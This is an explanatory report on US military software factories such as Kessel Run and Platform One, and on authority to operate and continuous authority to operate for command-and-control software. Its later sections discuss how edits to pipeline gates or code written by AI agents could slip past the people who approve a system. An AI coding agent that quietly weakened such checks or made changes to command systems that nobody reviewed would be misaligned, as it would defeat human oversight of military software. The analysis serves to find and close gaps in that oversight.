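# Software factories and continuous authority to operate as routes into US military command networks

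## How software gets permission to run on US military networks

Parts of the US military now write software much as commercial firms do, in small pieces that reach users within days or weeks. Organizations called software factories write it under a standing security approval, called continuous authority to operate, which lets them release changes without a new approval each time. Some of this software plans and directs military operations. AI coding agents, which write and change code by themselves, have begun to be used in this development work, which raises the question of what an agent could change in a command system and who would notice.

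A program has to go through the older, slower approval process once before it can get a standing approval.

### What command and control software does

Command and control is the military's name for how commanders direct their forces. They find out what is happening, decide what to do, give orders and track the results. An air operations center, the headquarters from which an air commander runs the flights over a whole region, does this every day. Planners collect requests for strikes, reconnaissance, cargo and refueling, and match them to the aircraft, crews and weapons available. They publish the result as the air tasking order, which lists each unit's missions for the day with their times and loads. Other officers track the aircraft in flight and redirect them when a target moves or a tanker breaks down.

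Software stores all of this, checks whether a tanker carries enough fuel for the fighters it will refuel, flags two missions that need the same aircraft, and draws the map. Officers make decisions from what is on the screen, and nobody recalculates a full day of flights by hand. A wrong fuel figure or takeoff time can therefore change what they order, even if nobody has tampered with the order itself.

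### Unclassified and secret networks

The Defense Department (DoD in its older documents, and DoW, for Department of War, in those since September 2025) runs separate networks for unclassified and secret information. Routine e-mail and contracting are on the unclassified networks. Operational plans are mostly on the secret ones, which have their own computers, log-ins and encryption. *DOW CIO Kirsten Davies Mandates Combatant Command IT Asset Transition to DISA* (Bennet, 2026) describes a plan to move the common-use networks of the combatant commands, the joint headquarters that direct US forces, to the Defense Information Systems Agency. The plan lists the unclassified and secret networks separately. Under the department's instruction on security approvals (DoD, 2022), a department-wide risk committee must approve connections between unclassified and secret networks.

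The department uses a scale of "impact levels" for systems in commercial clouds, with levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 in use (Comply Defense, *Secure Cloud Computing Architecture*). Level 2 is for public or low-sensitivity information, and level 6 is for secret information. Levels 4 and 5 both hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. Level 5 applies when the system counts as a "national security system", and has stricter and more expensive requirements. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a Georgetown University Center for Security and Emerging Technology study of the approval process, found that people interpret this criterion differently and that commanders tend to regard their own systems as critical.

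Developers often do not work on the secret network. In Carroll's example, a contractor needs an unclassified copy of the system to write and test updates before moving the code to the classified environment. That copy needs its own approval, and most programs secure it to level 5 as a precaution. The separation therefore keeps people on the unclassified network from logging in to the secret one, but the program still moves their code there.

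### The Risk Management Framework, step by step

A system on either network needs an authority to operate (ATO), a formal decision by a named official that its security risk is acceptable. The Software Engineering Institute's *Achieving Continuous ATO* (2020) explains that an ATO allows the program to place the system on a live network, connect it to other military systems and let users in. The procedure for getting an ATO is the Risk Management Framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian standards body, developed the framework so that federal agencies could comply with a law on information security.

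Before deciding whether to grant an ATO, the responsible official sets the authorization boundary, which is the set of components, connections and tools that the approval covers. For a flight-planning application, this might include the program, its database, the servers and the links to other systems. For a single component, such as a library of ready-made code, DoD does not require a separate ATO, only a shorter check called "Assess Only". The boundary therefore affects whether a later change is an adjustment to an approved system or needs its own approval.

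The owner then categorizes the system by the harm that would follow if its information leaked, was altered, or became unavailable. For a tool that plans flights, any of these could cause serious harm, and unnoticed alteration is the most relevant here.

The category determines the starting list of controls, which are the safeguards the program must have. A control may be technical, such as encryption, or procedural, such as a rule about who may install software. The national catalog has more than 1,000 controls, and Carroll says several hundred apply to most military and intelligence systems. The Software Engineering Institute gave about 924 as the typical number, all recorded in spreadsheets. The program tailors the list, puts the controls in place and gathers evidence of them, such as scan results, access policies and written descriptions of procedures.

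An assessor then checks whether the controls are in place and work as intended. Carroll found that methods ranged from verbal approval over the phone, to reviews of paperwork alone, to physical audits of the system. Some officials send assessors to read the code. Others get what Carroll calls "compliance theater", in which an assessor who does not understand the technology completes a checklist.

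Even a good assessment mainly covers security. A planning tool with strong passwords, current patches and complete logs could still get a fuel calculation wrong. DoD requires assessment reports to include results from developmental and operational tests, which may catch such an error, but the framework leaves the testing itself to other processes. An ATO is therefore weak evidence that anyone has examined what a particular line of code does.

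The program then submits an authorization package containing its security plan, the assessor's report and a schedule for repairing known weaknesses. The official can grant the ATO, grant it with conditions, permit testing only, or refuse. An ATO can last up to three years but often lasts one, because a program with no guaranteed funding for the following year cannot show that it will keep the system secure.

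After that the program has to monitor the system by recording changes, retesting controls and reporting what it finds. Continuous monitoring became a formal requirement in 2014, but according to Carroll, programs rarely achieve it, and officials tend to return to a system only when its ATO is about to expire.

The department is now replacing this framework, but it is keeping more of it than the announcements might suggest. DoD's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a chart from September 2025, lays out five phases (design, build, test, onboard, operations) and matches each to steps of the old framework. MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reports that the new principles include automation and real-time authority to operate. Carroll wrote in August 2026 that it was too early to tell how well the new construct works.

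### The authorizing official and the long wait

DoD requires every system to have an authorizing official, who grants or limits its authority to operate (ATO) and answers for the risk. Only government personnel may hold this role. Authorizing officials may delegate much of the preparatory work to a representative, but not the decision itself. They may downgrade or revoke an ATO at any time if the risk warrants it. For systems with "High" or "Very High" risk, the chief information officer of the military service or agency concerned must review the case before the ATO is issued. For nuclear command, control and communications, the authorizing official is the commander of US Strategic Command, who may delegate system-level responsibilities.

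One accountable person formally decides whether a piece of software may run on the network, but that person may be a general with hundreds of systems to cover and a handful of staff. Carroll describes officials who don't know many of the systems in their queue in depth, so they judge how careful a program has been by how complete its paperwork is.

Carroll searched public and internal government records for an official figure on how long approval takes and found none, either for the whole process or for any stage. The Software Engineering Institute gave an average of about six months, from a case study that goes back to 2018. Carroll also cites a cybersecurity firm's survey of 20 of its own projects, which found timelines of up to 36 months. These numbers are hard to compare because program managers start counting when they sign a contract, while authorizing officials start when they receive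 a complete package. A two-year wait is within the range that people in the process report, at least for a first approval.

Much of the delay comes before anyone examines the system. A new program has to find an authorizing official whose authority covers it, but there is no central directory of these officials. The Department of the Air Force has had more than two dozen, each responsible for a field such as aircraft, finance or space operations. At least one program faced a backlog of more than a year. Officials use different forms and prioritize different controls, and some keep their requirements on internal websites where getting access takes weeks or months. If a package lacks a document the official expected, the official sends it back and the program has to wait again.

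Incentives also favor delay. An authorizing official can get into trouble for approving a system that is later breached, but until recently risked very little by asking for another document. Congress tried to correct this in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which requires department-wide deadlines, written reasons for delays and a way to appeal them. Carroll considers the act the only reform so far that changes these incentives directly, but leaves open whether officials will apply it rigorously enough to matter.

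Getting software approved a second time can take almost as much work as the first. An ATO covers a system in a particular use, with particular people and procedures, so the same software needs another ATO for a different mission. Department policy encourages officials to reuse each other's assessments, but Carroll found that programs frequently give up on reuse and start a new package.

### How one small bug fix reaches the field

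All of this suited an older way of making software, in which a contractor worked for a long time and then delivered a large batch of new features. The department now wants small, frequent deliveries, according to *Software Engineering for Continuous Delivery of Warfighting Capability* (2025), from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The department's official route for buying software now relies on automated tools for development, integration, testing and certification, according to *Software Acquisition*, guidance from DAU, the department's acquisition university.

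A planning application in an air operations center might show some tankers taking off half an hour late because it mishandles airfields in time zones with half-hour offsets. In this hypothetical but ordinary case, the fix is two lines of code.

The application's code sits in a repository, a shared store that keeps the files and a history of who changed what and when. A developer makes the correction in a separate copy and submits it as a proposed change. A colleague compares the old and new lines. If the colleague is satisfied, the team merges the change into the main copy, from which it builds all later releases.

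Once the developer submits the change, an automated sequence called a pipeline carries out most of the remaining steps. It builds the program by converting human-readable code into a form a computer can run and adding the outside libraries the application needs. It runs tests, short programs that give the application known inputs and compare its answers with the correct ones. The developer has presumably added a test that uses a half-hour airfield. Scanners search for known security flaws and for passwords left in the code by mistake. Many teams run these checks before and after the merge, and a failure normally stops the process.

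The pipeline then packs the application into a container, a sealed bundle of the program and the supporting files it needs, so that it runs the same way on any suitable server. In the last step, deployment, the servers shut down the old container and start the new one, usually in a test environment first. If the operational system is on the secret network, the container must also pass through an approved transfer point, and tools on that network install it. The planners then see the right takeoff time.

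Whoever controls the pipeline has some control over all the software it produces. DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since September 8, 2026, requires military organizations to treat their pipelines as critical infrastructure and to authorize, monitor and protect them according to the missions that depend on them.

The technical part of such a fix can take less than a day, but under a traditional ATO, a significant change may have to go back to the authorizing official. Carroll found no precise definition of "significant". Two corrected lines of code probably don't count and a new data link to another command system probably does, but many changes fall in between. The program manager in Carroll's example can release such an update and ask for forgiveness later, or hold it for months while people in the field work with the old version.

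Waiting for approval can do harm too. A former intelligence officer whom Carroll quotes believed that civilians had died because of software while critical fixes were "sitting on the shelf" awaiting an ATO. Such pressure led Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, to set up a continuous authority to operate in 2018, which covered the pipeline rather than one fixed version of the software.

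## What a military software factory is

Kessel Run was among the first of what the Defense Department calls software factories. The department had 29 in 2022 (Breaking Defense, 2022) and more than 50 by March 2025 (Department of Defense, *The State of DevSecOps*, 2025). DevSecOps means putting development, security and operations staff on one team so that they don't pass software from office to office.

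The Department of Defense defines a software factory as "a collection of people, tools, and processes" with which teams continuously deliver software to a particular community of users, using automation in place of manual steps. This broad definition doesn't specify who employs the programmers, what the software is for, or how carefully anyone checks it. An older, more mechanical definition, which Urlwin quotes from the department's software modernization strategy, described "a software assembly plant" with several pipelines. A factory can still have more than one. The department's *CI/CD Pipeline* (continuous integration and continuous delivery) explains that business systems, command and control systems, and embedded systems need different pipelines.

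### Contractors' programs, shared platforms and training units

A factory differs from a contractor's program mainly in who directs the daily work and how often it reaches users. In a conventional program, the government writes the requirements, a company builds to them, and users see the result near the end. A factory releases something small, watches people use it, and decides what to build next. A program can use modern methods without being a factory. In a 2022 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, 39 major weapon programs said they took a modern approach to software, but only 10 used a software factory, according to FedScoop's *DOD still lags in delivering software for weapons systems*.

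Contractors may write most of the code in either case. The Air force's Platform One had 5 officers, 3 civilian employees and about 200 contractors in 2022, according to a RAND count cited on *Platform One*, a product page by the vendor Carahsoft.

Platform One, which dates from 2018, is also the main example of a shared development platform. It supplies what other teams need to build and release their own applications. GovCIO Media & Research's *Platform One Tackles Next Phase in Software Delivery* (2025) describes three of its products. Iron Bank is a store of containers that Platform One has vetted, and has had a secret-level version since 2023. Big Bang is a ready-made set of tools for running a pipeline and monitoring its output. Party Bus lets teams develop and deploy applications without setting up their own environment. The F-35 fighter program is a Platform One customer.

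The department also counts Platform One as a factory, one that builds pipelines for others. But its engineers do not need to know what a customer's application does, and the customer's programmers may know little about the containers it runs in. Iron Bank held more than 1,200 containers by early 2025, about two thirds of them open-source. A mistake in a widely used container could affect many programs at once.

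Training units are harder to separate from other software factories. The Army Software Factory opened in April 2021 at a community college in Austin, Texas. In Nextgov's *How the Army Software Factory Preps Soldiers for Future Battlefields* (2021), General Murray said combat units would need soldiers able to rewrite code "at a moment's notice", and the factory was supposed to produce them. It still has that role, and Austin Community College's *ACC, U.S. Army deepen landmark partnership to redefine military technical training* (2026) announced a new ten-year, $16 million agreement. The factory also delivers software to the field. *Infantry officer finds new mission at Army Software Factory* (Fath, 2026) describes its tool for reporting combat power and supplies, which several Army divisions now use in place of radio calls and spreadsheets. Someone at a training factory told the Defense Department's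 researchers of days with 20 software deployments, so a training unit may release code as often as any other factory.

### Kessel Run, from a whiteboard to the air tasking order

In October 2016, members of the Defense Innovation Board, outside technology experts who advise the secretary of defense, visited the air operations center at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar. They found airmen planning the day's aerial refueling with a spreadsheet, a whiteboard, colored magnets and marker pens, according to *Changing The Story* (Eddins, 2018), written for the Air Force's *Airman* magazine. If the missions changed, the airmen had to erase everything and start over. Their official planning software dated to the 1991 Gulf War, and the contract to update it had been stalled for years.

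The Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, a Pentagon office that worked with technology firms, already had a team developing a planning tool with the software company Pivotal. Pivotal was hosting Air Force programmers at its San Francisco office. The joint team flew to Qatar, sat next to the planners and built a tanker-planning program called Jigsaw. Eddins reports that the whiteboard method had taken six people eight hours, and that one person could do the job in three hours with Jigsaw.

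The other famous numbers come from Bryon Kroger, then an Air Force captain and one of Kessel Run's founders. He told Eddins that Jigsaw took 120 days and cost about $1.5 million to build and deploy. He said it then saved 400,000 to 500,000 pounds of fuel a week and let the center manage with one tanker fewer, which he valued at $750,000 to $1 million a week. Kroger also said the Air Force recouped its cost in one week, but his other figures imply a week and a half to two weeks. Either would be a remarkable return, but the account relies on Kroger, who had more reason than most to be proud of the project.

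Meanwhile, in July 2017, the Air Force canceled the old contract, AOC 10.2, under which Northrop Grumman was to modernize the air operations centers. The project was more than three years late, and its cost had grown from $374 million to $745 million. *Kessel Run* (Ward, 2019) puts the amount actually spent at $430 million over ten years. Also in 2017, the Air Force turned the Qatar collaboration into a standing organization with offices in Boston and named it Kessel Run, after a smugglers' route in *Star Wars*.

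Programmers at Kessel Run worked in pairs, writing code together at one computer. By late 2018 the factory had 13 development teams, and the pairs within each team changed every day so that everyone got to know the team's work. They tested code as they wrote it and combined it daily with the other teams' code. Nobody wore a uniform or used rank on the development floor. One early product, Chainsaw, was for dynamic targeting, meaning strikes on targets that come up during the day. Airmen had been entering the same information up to a dozen times across 22 applications. The first version of Chainsaw cut the number of applications to 17 and copied the coordinates to all the forms after a single entry.

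Ward reports that Kessel Run also fielded an accredited development platform on the secret network at Al Udeid in under 130 days. His account is admiring, and it appeared in a study by the Defense Innovation Board, whose visit had started the project.

The biggest step was replacing the Theater Battle Management Core System, which air operations centers had used since 2000 to produce the air tasking order. Kessel Run's successor is the Kessel Run All-Domain Operations Suite, or KRADOS, a set of linked applications that includes Jigsaw. After KRADOS reached its first usable release in 2022, the 609th Air Operations Center in Qatar became the first to plan, monitor and execute the air tasking order without the old system, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Air Force Unit Replaces Legacy IT with Kessel Run's New Software*. Some planning steps that had taken eight hours now took two or three.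 Those figures presumably come from the program itself, since the article is built around an interview with Kessel Run's commander, Col. Richard Lopez.

In *Rapid software delivery is possible inside DoW*, Kroger later reported that Kessel Run, at its peak, took five applications from concept to operations in an average of 124 days and cut the time needed for target development, the military work of analyzing and preparing targets, by 85%. He also reported that Section 31, the Space Force's first software factory, took eight applications from concept to operations in an average of 64 days, and that one of them cut the time needed to check for possible collisions in orbit from three hours to 15 minutes. Kroger now runs Rise8, a company that develops military software, and the article promotes his model for the next generation of factories. He is more persuasive when he concedes, against his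 own interest, that the successes did not scale. He blames leadership turnover, a diluted mission and millions spent on custom platforms when better commercial ones were for sale.

### The move to a single vendor

In 2025 Kessel Run gave up its mixed teams, in which airmen and government civilians wrote code alongside contract engineers who charged by the hour. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Software Startup, Kessel Run, Pivots 'Back to the Future'* describes the new arrangement, which Lopez called "government-led, vendor-managed". Vendors' employees now write the code, and government engineers manage them. Several companies used to supply people to the same teams, but each portfolio of products now goes to one vendor, which has to deliver a working capability.

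Lopez argued that industry had asked for this and that it would make vendors more accountable. He denied that it was a return to the old system, because government staff would still work with the vendors every day. An engineer who had been at Kessel Run since 2019, and who spoke anonymously for fear of repercussions, disagreed. The engineer thought the military had always developed software this way and had mostly got "monstrosities" from it, and doubted that the Air Force knew how to write contracts for work whose requirements change every few weeks.

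Brian Beachkofski, who led Kessel Run from 2020 to 2022, was most concerned with whom the manager answers to. The old teams had government product managers, whose job was to make sure users got what they needed. A conventional program manager checks cost, schedule and performance against the contract. If program managers replace product managers, a tool may satisfy its contract and still be awkward for the planners to use.

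Kroger supported much of the change. He said that Kessel Run was already "failing" by 2022, the year of KRADOS's first usable release. Most Air Force programmers came for six months, so half the staff turned over twice a year. Those who came for three years then moved to jobs that involved no programming. The commander and senior staff changed every two years. He pointed out that the Air Force needed good software sooner than the ten years it would take to train programmers with that much experience.

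Kessel Run has become a large buyer. It now houses the program office for all 21 air operations centers, and in February 2026 it began a project to develop their next generation, with AI among the technologies it wants. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run Launches Program for 'Next-Gen' Air Operations Center* gives June 2027 as the target for a contract. The draft request for proposals has since slipped from August to September 2026 and the final one from November to January, according to Defense Daily's *Air Force Mulls Draft Solicitation On Future Air Operations Center Weapon System*. Defense One's *Air Force wants AI in its air-ops command-and-control system* (2026) reports that the Air Force wants one prime contractor to act as systems integrator, responsible for making the parts work together. This looks much like the arrangement Kessel Run was created to replace, although the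 Air Force says it wants a fast and flexible contract this time.

### How many people know the code

Nobody in these accounts says how many people understood a given Kessel Run application before the change, or how many do now, but the number of government staff who do has fairly clearly fallen. Airmen, civil servants and employees of several companies used to work in the same code and swap programming partners daily. Under the new model, one vendor's staff know a portfolio's code in detail, while government engineers know the portfolio only as managers would. Lopez stressed that the government still owns the code. Ownership lets the Air Force hand the work to another company, but it won't help an officer judge whether an odd change to the tanker planner is a mistake.

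The old model's advantage was smaller than it sounds, because people who leave after six months take most of what they have learned with them. A vendor that keeps the same engineers for years may well understand its portfolio better than the mixed teams did, but fewer people outside the vendor can notice when something is wrong.

The Army's main software center, now called the Army Software and Innovation Center, used to keep a permanent team on each program it supported. According to Breaking Defense (2026), it now moves developers between projects as needs arise, and some assignments last only weeks.

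AI coding agents could take this much further. *The Make-or-Buy Line has Moved* (Green, 2026) describes an Army pilot in which Green used agents to build a searchable collection of about 60,000 pages of acquisition law and policy. By a standard government costing method, four developers would have needed 12 to 13 months to produce the project's 9,500 lines of code. Green finished it in two weekends, using less than 20 hours of his attention and about $1,700 of AI usage. He then handed it to a teammate who had not worked on it and who would maintain it with his own agents.

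Green offers this as a success, and for a legal reference tool it probably was. He doesn't say how much of the code he read, but to read all of it in the time he had, he would have needed to read at least 475 lines an hour and do nothing else. His teammate received instructions and a description of the design in plain English. These explain what the software is supposed to do, but quite possibly no one knows in detail what it does.

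### The other services' factories

Every service now has some version of a software factory. The Navy's is Black Pearl, whose first leader, Ken Kato, had been one of Kessel Run's founding hires. The Army has a factory in Austin, and it wants most of its software teams to use a shared development platform at the Software and Innovation Center. The Air Force has the most. When Air Force Materiel Command set up a software directorate in 2023, the directorate's first inventory covered about 30 separate software activities.

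The Marine Corps Software Factory began in March 2023 as a three-year pilot in the same Austin quarters as the Army's, and released its first applications in 2024. It is now becoming a permanent organization, the Digital Operations Group (Vincent, *Marine Corps Software Factory transitions into new Digital Operations Group*, December 1, 2026). The Marine Corps is also creating an enlisted specialty, 0673, for Marines who will build and maintain software, data and AI capabilities inside forward-deployed units. The Austin office will oversee these teams and help train them. The specialty addresses Kroger's complaint that Air Force programmers had no career to stay for. It also means more people, in more places, will be changing software that units rely on.

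### Sorting factories by what their code touches

The Defense Department sorts factories by purpose. Some build software for mission-critical systems, some train people or build pipelines, and others bring in work from universities, small businesses and state governments. These categories are a poor guide to how much harm a bad release could do. The department's showcase of modern development, for example, is a system that tracks recruits through enlistment and is updated every two weeks. At the other extreme, the U.S. Air Force lists weapons, mission computing and sensors among the product lines of its software engineering groups. Both kinds of team may use similar tools and describe their work in the same terms.

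| What the code touches | Example | What an unnoticed error could do |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | The recruit-tracking system | Delay an enlistment or lose a file |
| Reports on one's own forces | The Army factory's tool for combat power and supplies | Show a commander ammunition that a unit doesn't have |
| Planning and direction of operations | Jigsaw and the rest of KRADOS | Send a tanker to the wrong place, or too late |
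| Weapons and aircraft | Air Force code for mission computers and sensors | Make the equipment itself malfunction |
| Other developers' work | Platform One's containers and pipelines | Put the same flaw into many programs |

Planning tools matter most for influence over command, because officers give orders based on what they show. Reporting tools come close behind, because a commander who believes a battalion has three days of ammunition will use that battalion differently from one who believes it has one. An office tool can also become a planning tool. This happens to a scheduling application that records which crews are on leave when an operations center starts using it to assign flights, and its programmers may not know about the change.

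### When a deployed unit writes its own software

The new Marine teams are a useful test of the department's definition. Suppose three Marines with the new specialty, deployed with a headquarters in the Pacific, write a program that matches supply requests to available boats. They are people with tools and a definite community of users at the headquarters. If they send each change through an automated pipeline that Austin maintains, they are in effect a branch of the Austin factory. If one of them instead writes the program on a laptop and passes it around, the users may not see a difference, but the unit has no factory, because no automated pipeline builds, tests or records the program.

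Soldiers who build tools inside the Army's existing data platforms are harder to classify. *Every Soldier a Software Builder* (Joyce, 2026) explains that platforms such as Army Vantage, a data system made by Palantir, include features for making small applications and AI agents. The platform already has its authority to operate, and whatever a soldier builds inside it inherits that approval without a separate review. Joyce calls these people soldier-developers and says they are not software engineers. For example, they automate a tedious planning task or make an agent for a wargame.

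It seems sensible to reserve the word "factory" for organizations that run a pipeline and are responsible for what it produces, and to treat soldier-developers as users of someone else's pipeline. Read literally, the definition could include them, since their work involves people, tools, users and plenty of automation. But the automation belongs to the platform, and the soldier may have no colleague who reads the code and no tests apart from use. Their tools can still matter to a commander. Joyce observes that soldiers change posts often and that a tool only its builder can maintain disappears when the builder leaves. He considers this a healthy way to weed out bad tools, though a headquarters that depended on one might disagree. He proposes that every platform automatically record each tool's builder, purpose, data and number of users in an Army-wide list.

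## What continuous authority to operate permits

Continuous authority to operate (cATO), the standing approval that Kessel Run obtained, allows a program to release changes as soon as they pass agreed checks. It applies only inside an authorization boundary and only to a system that already has an ordinary ATO. People who work on defense software also use the term loosely for almost any fast approval.

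### How one unit's memo became department policy

The idea of continuous authority to operate is older than Kessel Run. FedRAMP (2018), the federal program that approves commercial cloud services, traces it to April 2010, when the White House budget office told agencies to move from point-in-time approvals to ongoing ones. Eight years later, few military programs had anything like it.

On April 18, 2018, Lauren Knausenberger, an Air Force authorizing official, approved what she called ongoing authorization for Kessel Run. Kroger coined the name "continuous authority to operate" (cATO) for it, according to *History*, published by his company, Rise8. The first two applications to use it, Raven and Marauder, ran on the secret network. By the company's account, Kessel Run could produce a complete, current authorization package for every release. If so, the official had the same kind of evidence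 as under a traditional ATO, and the program had eliminated only the wait. Carroll instead describes the arrangement as an approval of the pipeline. People still disagree about which of the two a cATO should be.

Other organizations wanted the same speed. Rise8 complains that they got it without doing the work, through "political favor" and the use of particular technologies, and calls the result "Shadow ATO". Rise8 sells its own method for continuous approval, so it has a reason to criticize the others. Still, the department did set common conditions in February 2022, when David McKeown, its senior information security officer, signed the DoD memo *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)*. The memo also moved the decision to a higher level. An authorizing official who thinks a system is ready has to take the request to the chief information security officer of the service or agency, and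 the two present it to the department's own chief information security officer.

Detailed criteria for judging these requests followed in 2024. MeriTalk reported that the department also released an implementation guide for software factories on April 11 that year.

The Army's later policy, *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (Army, December 2024), leaves the power to approve or deny a cATO with the Army's chief information officer. This doesn't fully match McKeown's memo, and the policy has no step for sending the request on to the department.

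### The three competencies and the evidence for them

McKeown's memo requires a system to have continuous monitoring, active cyber defense, and an approved design for the development process. DoD's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* lists the evidence a program must submit for each.

Continuous monitoring was already part of the old framework, but for a cATO the program must also show the authorizing official the results on a dashboard. Each control has its own schedule, so software may check some controls every second, while a person may check others once a year. The program must demonstrate the dashboard working, with alerts that reach security staff. It also submits a diagram of the authorization boundary, including data flows and every external connection, and a statement of how much risk it will tolerate. In the Army's version, the authorizing official approves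 the thresholds that trigger the dashboard's alarms.

Active cyber defense is the ability to respond to an attack while it is happening. McKeown ruled out programs that only scan for flaws and install patches. A program needs an arrangement with a cybersecurity service provider, which monitors and defends military networks for their owners. An outside party must try to break into both the development and operational environments within 90 days, and again every year. Some defenses must act without waiting for a person. DoD expects the platform to shut down bad containers automatically, and the Army asks for defensive responses that officials have approved in advance.

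For the third competency, the program follows a "reference design", a department-approved template for arranging pipelines and the platform they run on. McKeown said the purpose was to prevent human errors, interference by suppliers and "unintended code". The program must describe and demonstrate each control gate, a point where the pipeline stops a release that fails some condition. It must also keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components, for every product that passes through the pipeline.

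This competency also covers staff. Assessors review training records and an organization chart, and they check whether the program has a working group on insider threats and separates duties so that no one person controls too much. DoD suggests pair programming as one protection against a malicious insider, though Kessel Run's teams programmed in pairs for other reasons.

Most of this evidence describes the factory. The main items about a particular release are its bills of materials and its scan and test results, and software generates nearly all of them.

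### What the approval covers and how it ends

Under DoD's narrow definition, an organization with a cATO may keep assessing and deploying subsystems that meet its risk tolerances, for use inside a system's authorization boundary. The underlying ATO stays in force, and the cATO changes only what the program must do to renew it. A program can't apply for a cATO while its ATO has any finding of "High" or "Very High" risk.

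There are two ways to draw the boundary. In the simpler one, the factory runs the software it builds, and one boundary covers both activities, as on Platform One's Party Bus. In the other, the factory sends its software to a system with its own ATO. DoD's example is the Forge, a factory whose software runs on Navy ships, each with a separate ATO. The factory and the ships then need agreements for sending software to the ships and returning results and feedback to the factory. A factory may therefore be free to release software every day, but delivery still depends on what the receiving system's official has agreed to accept.

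Unlike a traditional ATO, which lapses unless somebody renews it, a cATO from the department has no expiry date and continues unless somebody stops it. The reasoning comes from National Institute of Standards and Technology guidance, which Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization* quotes. Instead of setting a termination date, the official is supposed to set how often to review the risk and decide at each review whether it is still acceptable. An event such as an attack can also prompt a decision.

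When monitoring reveals a problem, the cybersecurity service provider and the program's security assessor investigate and try to fix it. If the problem exceeds the agreed thresholds, either may start a review, after which the department's chief information security officer may revoke the continuous authority to operate. McKeown listed poor security, a change in the department's risk tolerance, and an incident caused by bad practices as possible grounds for revocation.

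When a cATO is revoked, the system returns to its ordinary ATO and keeps running if the previous authorizing official consents. Software released under the cATO stays in place unless someone separately decides to remove it.

### Four changes to a planning tool

Specific changes make the scope of the permission easier to see. Suppose the tanker-planning application with the time-zone bug has a cATO, and one boundary covers both the factory and the servers in the operations center.

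Correcting the takeoff times is the easy case because the fix adds no component, opens no connection and leaves the pipeline unchanged. If the fix passes the gates, the team can release it the same day, and the authorizing official may never learn of it.

Next, the team wants to connect the planner to an Army supply system to get data on how much fuel each airfield holds. The planner's boundary diagram doesn't show this link, so the evidence behind the cATO would no longer describe the system. The official has to decide on the link, and the supply system also has an authorizing official. McKeown wrote that a goal of cATO was to "formalize and monitor the connections" between systems, so it would be odd to treat a new one as routine.

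Suppose instead that the link already exists and carries takeoff times, and the team starts sending fuel loads over it too. The diagram shows the connection but may not show the new data. DoD has no rule that clearly settles this. FedRAMP gives more guidance for civilian cloud services by sorting changes according to their consequences. In FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, an "adaptive" change needs only small revisions to the security plan, while a "transformative" one needs much more planning. The military criteria have no such scale, so the answer depends heavily on how someone drew the boundary.

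An edit to the pipeline itself is more troubling. A developer might raise the number of known flaws a release can contain before the scanner blocks it, or drop a slow test that keeps failing for no good reason. Neither edit changes the planner, but the program won its cATO partly by describing and demonstrating these gates. Once a gate is weakened, later releases can pass that the old gate would have stopped.

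DoD requires programs to monitor the pipeline, and the Army (2024) certifies pipelines under a separate policy, *Army Development, Security, and Operations Pipeline Certification*. So a change to a gate ought to go back to whoever approved the gate, but such changes are hard to notice. DoD wants factories to define their infrastructure and configuration as code, which keeps the servers consistent but puts the settings in files that people edit and merge like any others. A change to a gate can therefore look much like a bug fix, and the DoD criteria do not spell out a separate approval for it. The main protection is separation of duties, if the people who write the planner can't also merge changes to its gates.

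In the last case, the team keeps everything else the same and hands the programming to AI coding agents. Adding an agent probably requires a decision at first, because it is a new tool and needs an external connection if its model runs elsewhere. Once the official has accepted the tool, the criteria do not distinguish between a team whose agents write 5% of its code and one whose agents write 95%. The planner runs in the same place, with the same connections and gates. However, the assessment of the team would be out of date, because it covered the training and duties of people who no longer write the code.

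The department filled part of this gap with its September 2026 instruction on software. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that teams must treat AI-generated code as unverified input and put it through the same reviews and security tests as human-written code. A human must approve changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions. Teams must also record which models and versions they used and include this in the evidence for the software. An authorizing official could learn from these records that the code's authors had changed, but would have to check them, because the instruction doesn't make that change a reason to reconsider the cATO.

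### A year of releases under each system

To illustrate what a cATO changes with invented figures, suppose a team finishes a release every 15 days, or 24 in a 360-day year. Every fourth release contains a change that the authorizing official considers significant and takes 60 days to review. The team keeps one main copy of the code, so the next three releases build on the significant one and can't go out before it.

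Under a traditional ATO, users then get four releases at once every 60 days. The oldest has waited 60 days, and the others 45, 30 and 15, for an average wait of 37.5 days.

Under a cATO, 21 of the 24 releases pass the gates and reach users after one day. Two fail a scan and take ten days each to resolve. One adds a new connection and still needs the 60-day review, so the team keeps it in a separate copy during the review. The total wait is 21 + 20 + 60 = 101 days, or about 4.2 days per release.

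| Invented example, one year | Traditional ATO | cATO |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries to users | 6 | 24 |
| Average wait for a finished release | 37.5 days | 4.2 days |
| Releases the official reviewed first | 6 | 1 |
| Releases the official did not review | 18 | 23 |

Even under the old system, the official reviewed only a quarter of the releases. Continuous authority to operate removes the review of the other five significant changes and nearly all of the waiting.

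For a security patch, that is a clear gain. But a harmful error that the tests miss also arrives sooner. Under the old schedule, it would have sat for weeks before anyone used it, and a tester or another developer might have found it in that time. The example probably exaggerates both effects, since a sensible official would approve an urgent patch quickly, and a team under a traditional ATO could also keep separate copies.

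### Other arrangements that sound similar

The department has several other ways of speeding up approvals, and people often confuse them with cATO.

In 2019 the Air Force introduced a fast-track ATO for applications that run on cloud platforms it had already approved. Carroll says such a platform can meet more than 80% of the required controls, leaving the rest to the program. This speeds up a single approval but does not give the program standing permission to release whatever it builds afterward.

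Reciprocity is the official term for reusing another organization's security assessment. Carroll gives two reasons why programs often give up on it, besides the officials' different forms and controls. Officials can't search each other's records, and when they learn of a useful assessment, its owner has to grant them access by hand. They also gain little from relying on a colleague's judgment. A 2024 department playbook tells officials to take disputes to the chief information officer, but that doesn't help when they don't know an assessment exists.

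These failures also limit cATO. A factory like the Forge has to persuade the officials responsible for the receiving systems to accept its evidence. If each official wants a separate package, the factory's own cATO won't get the software to users any sooner.

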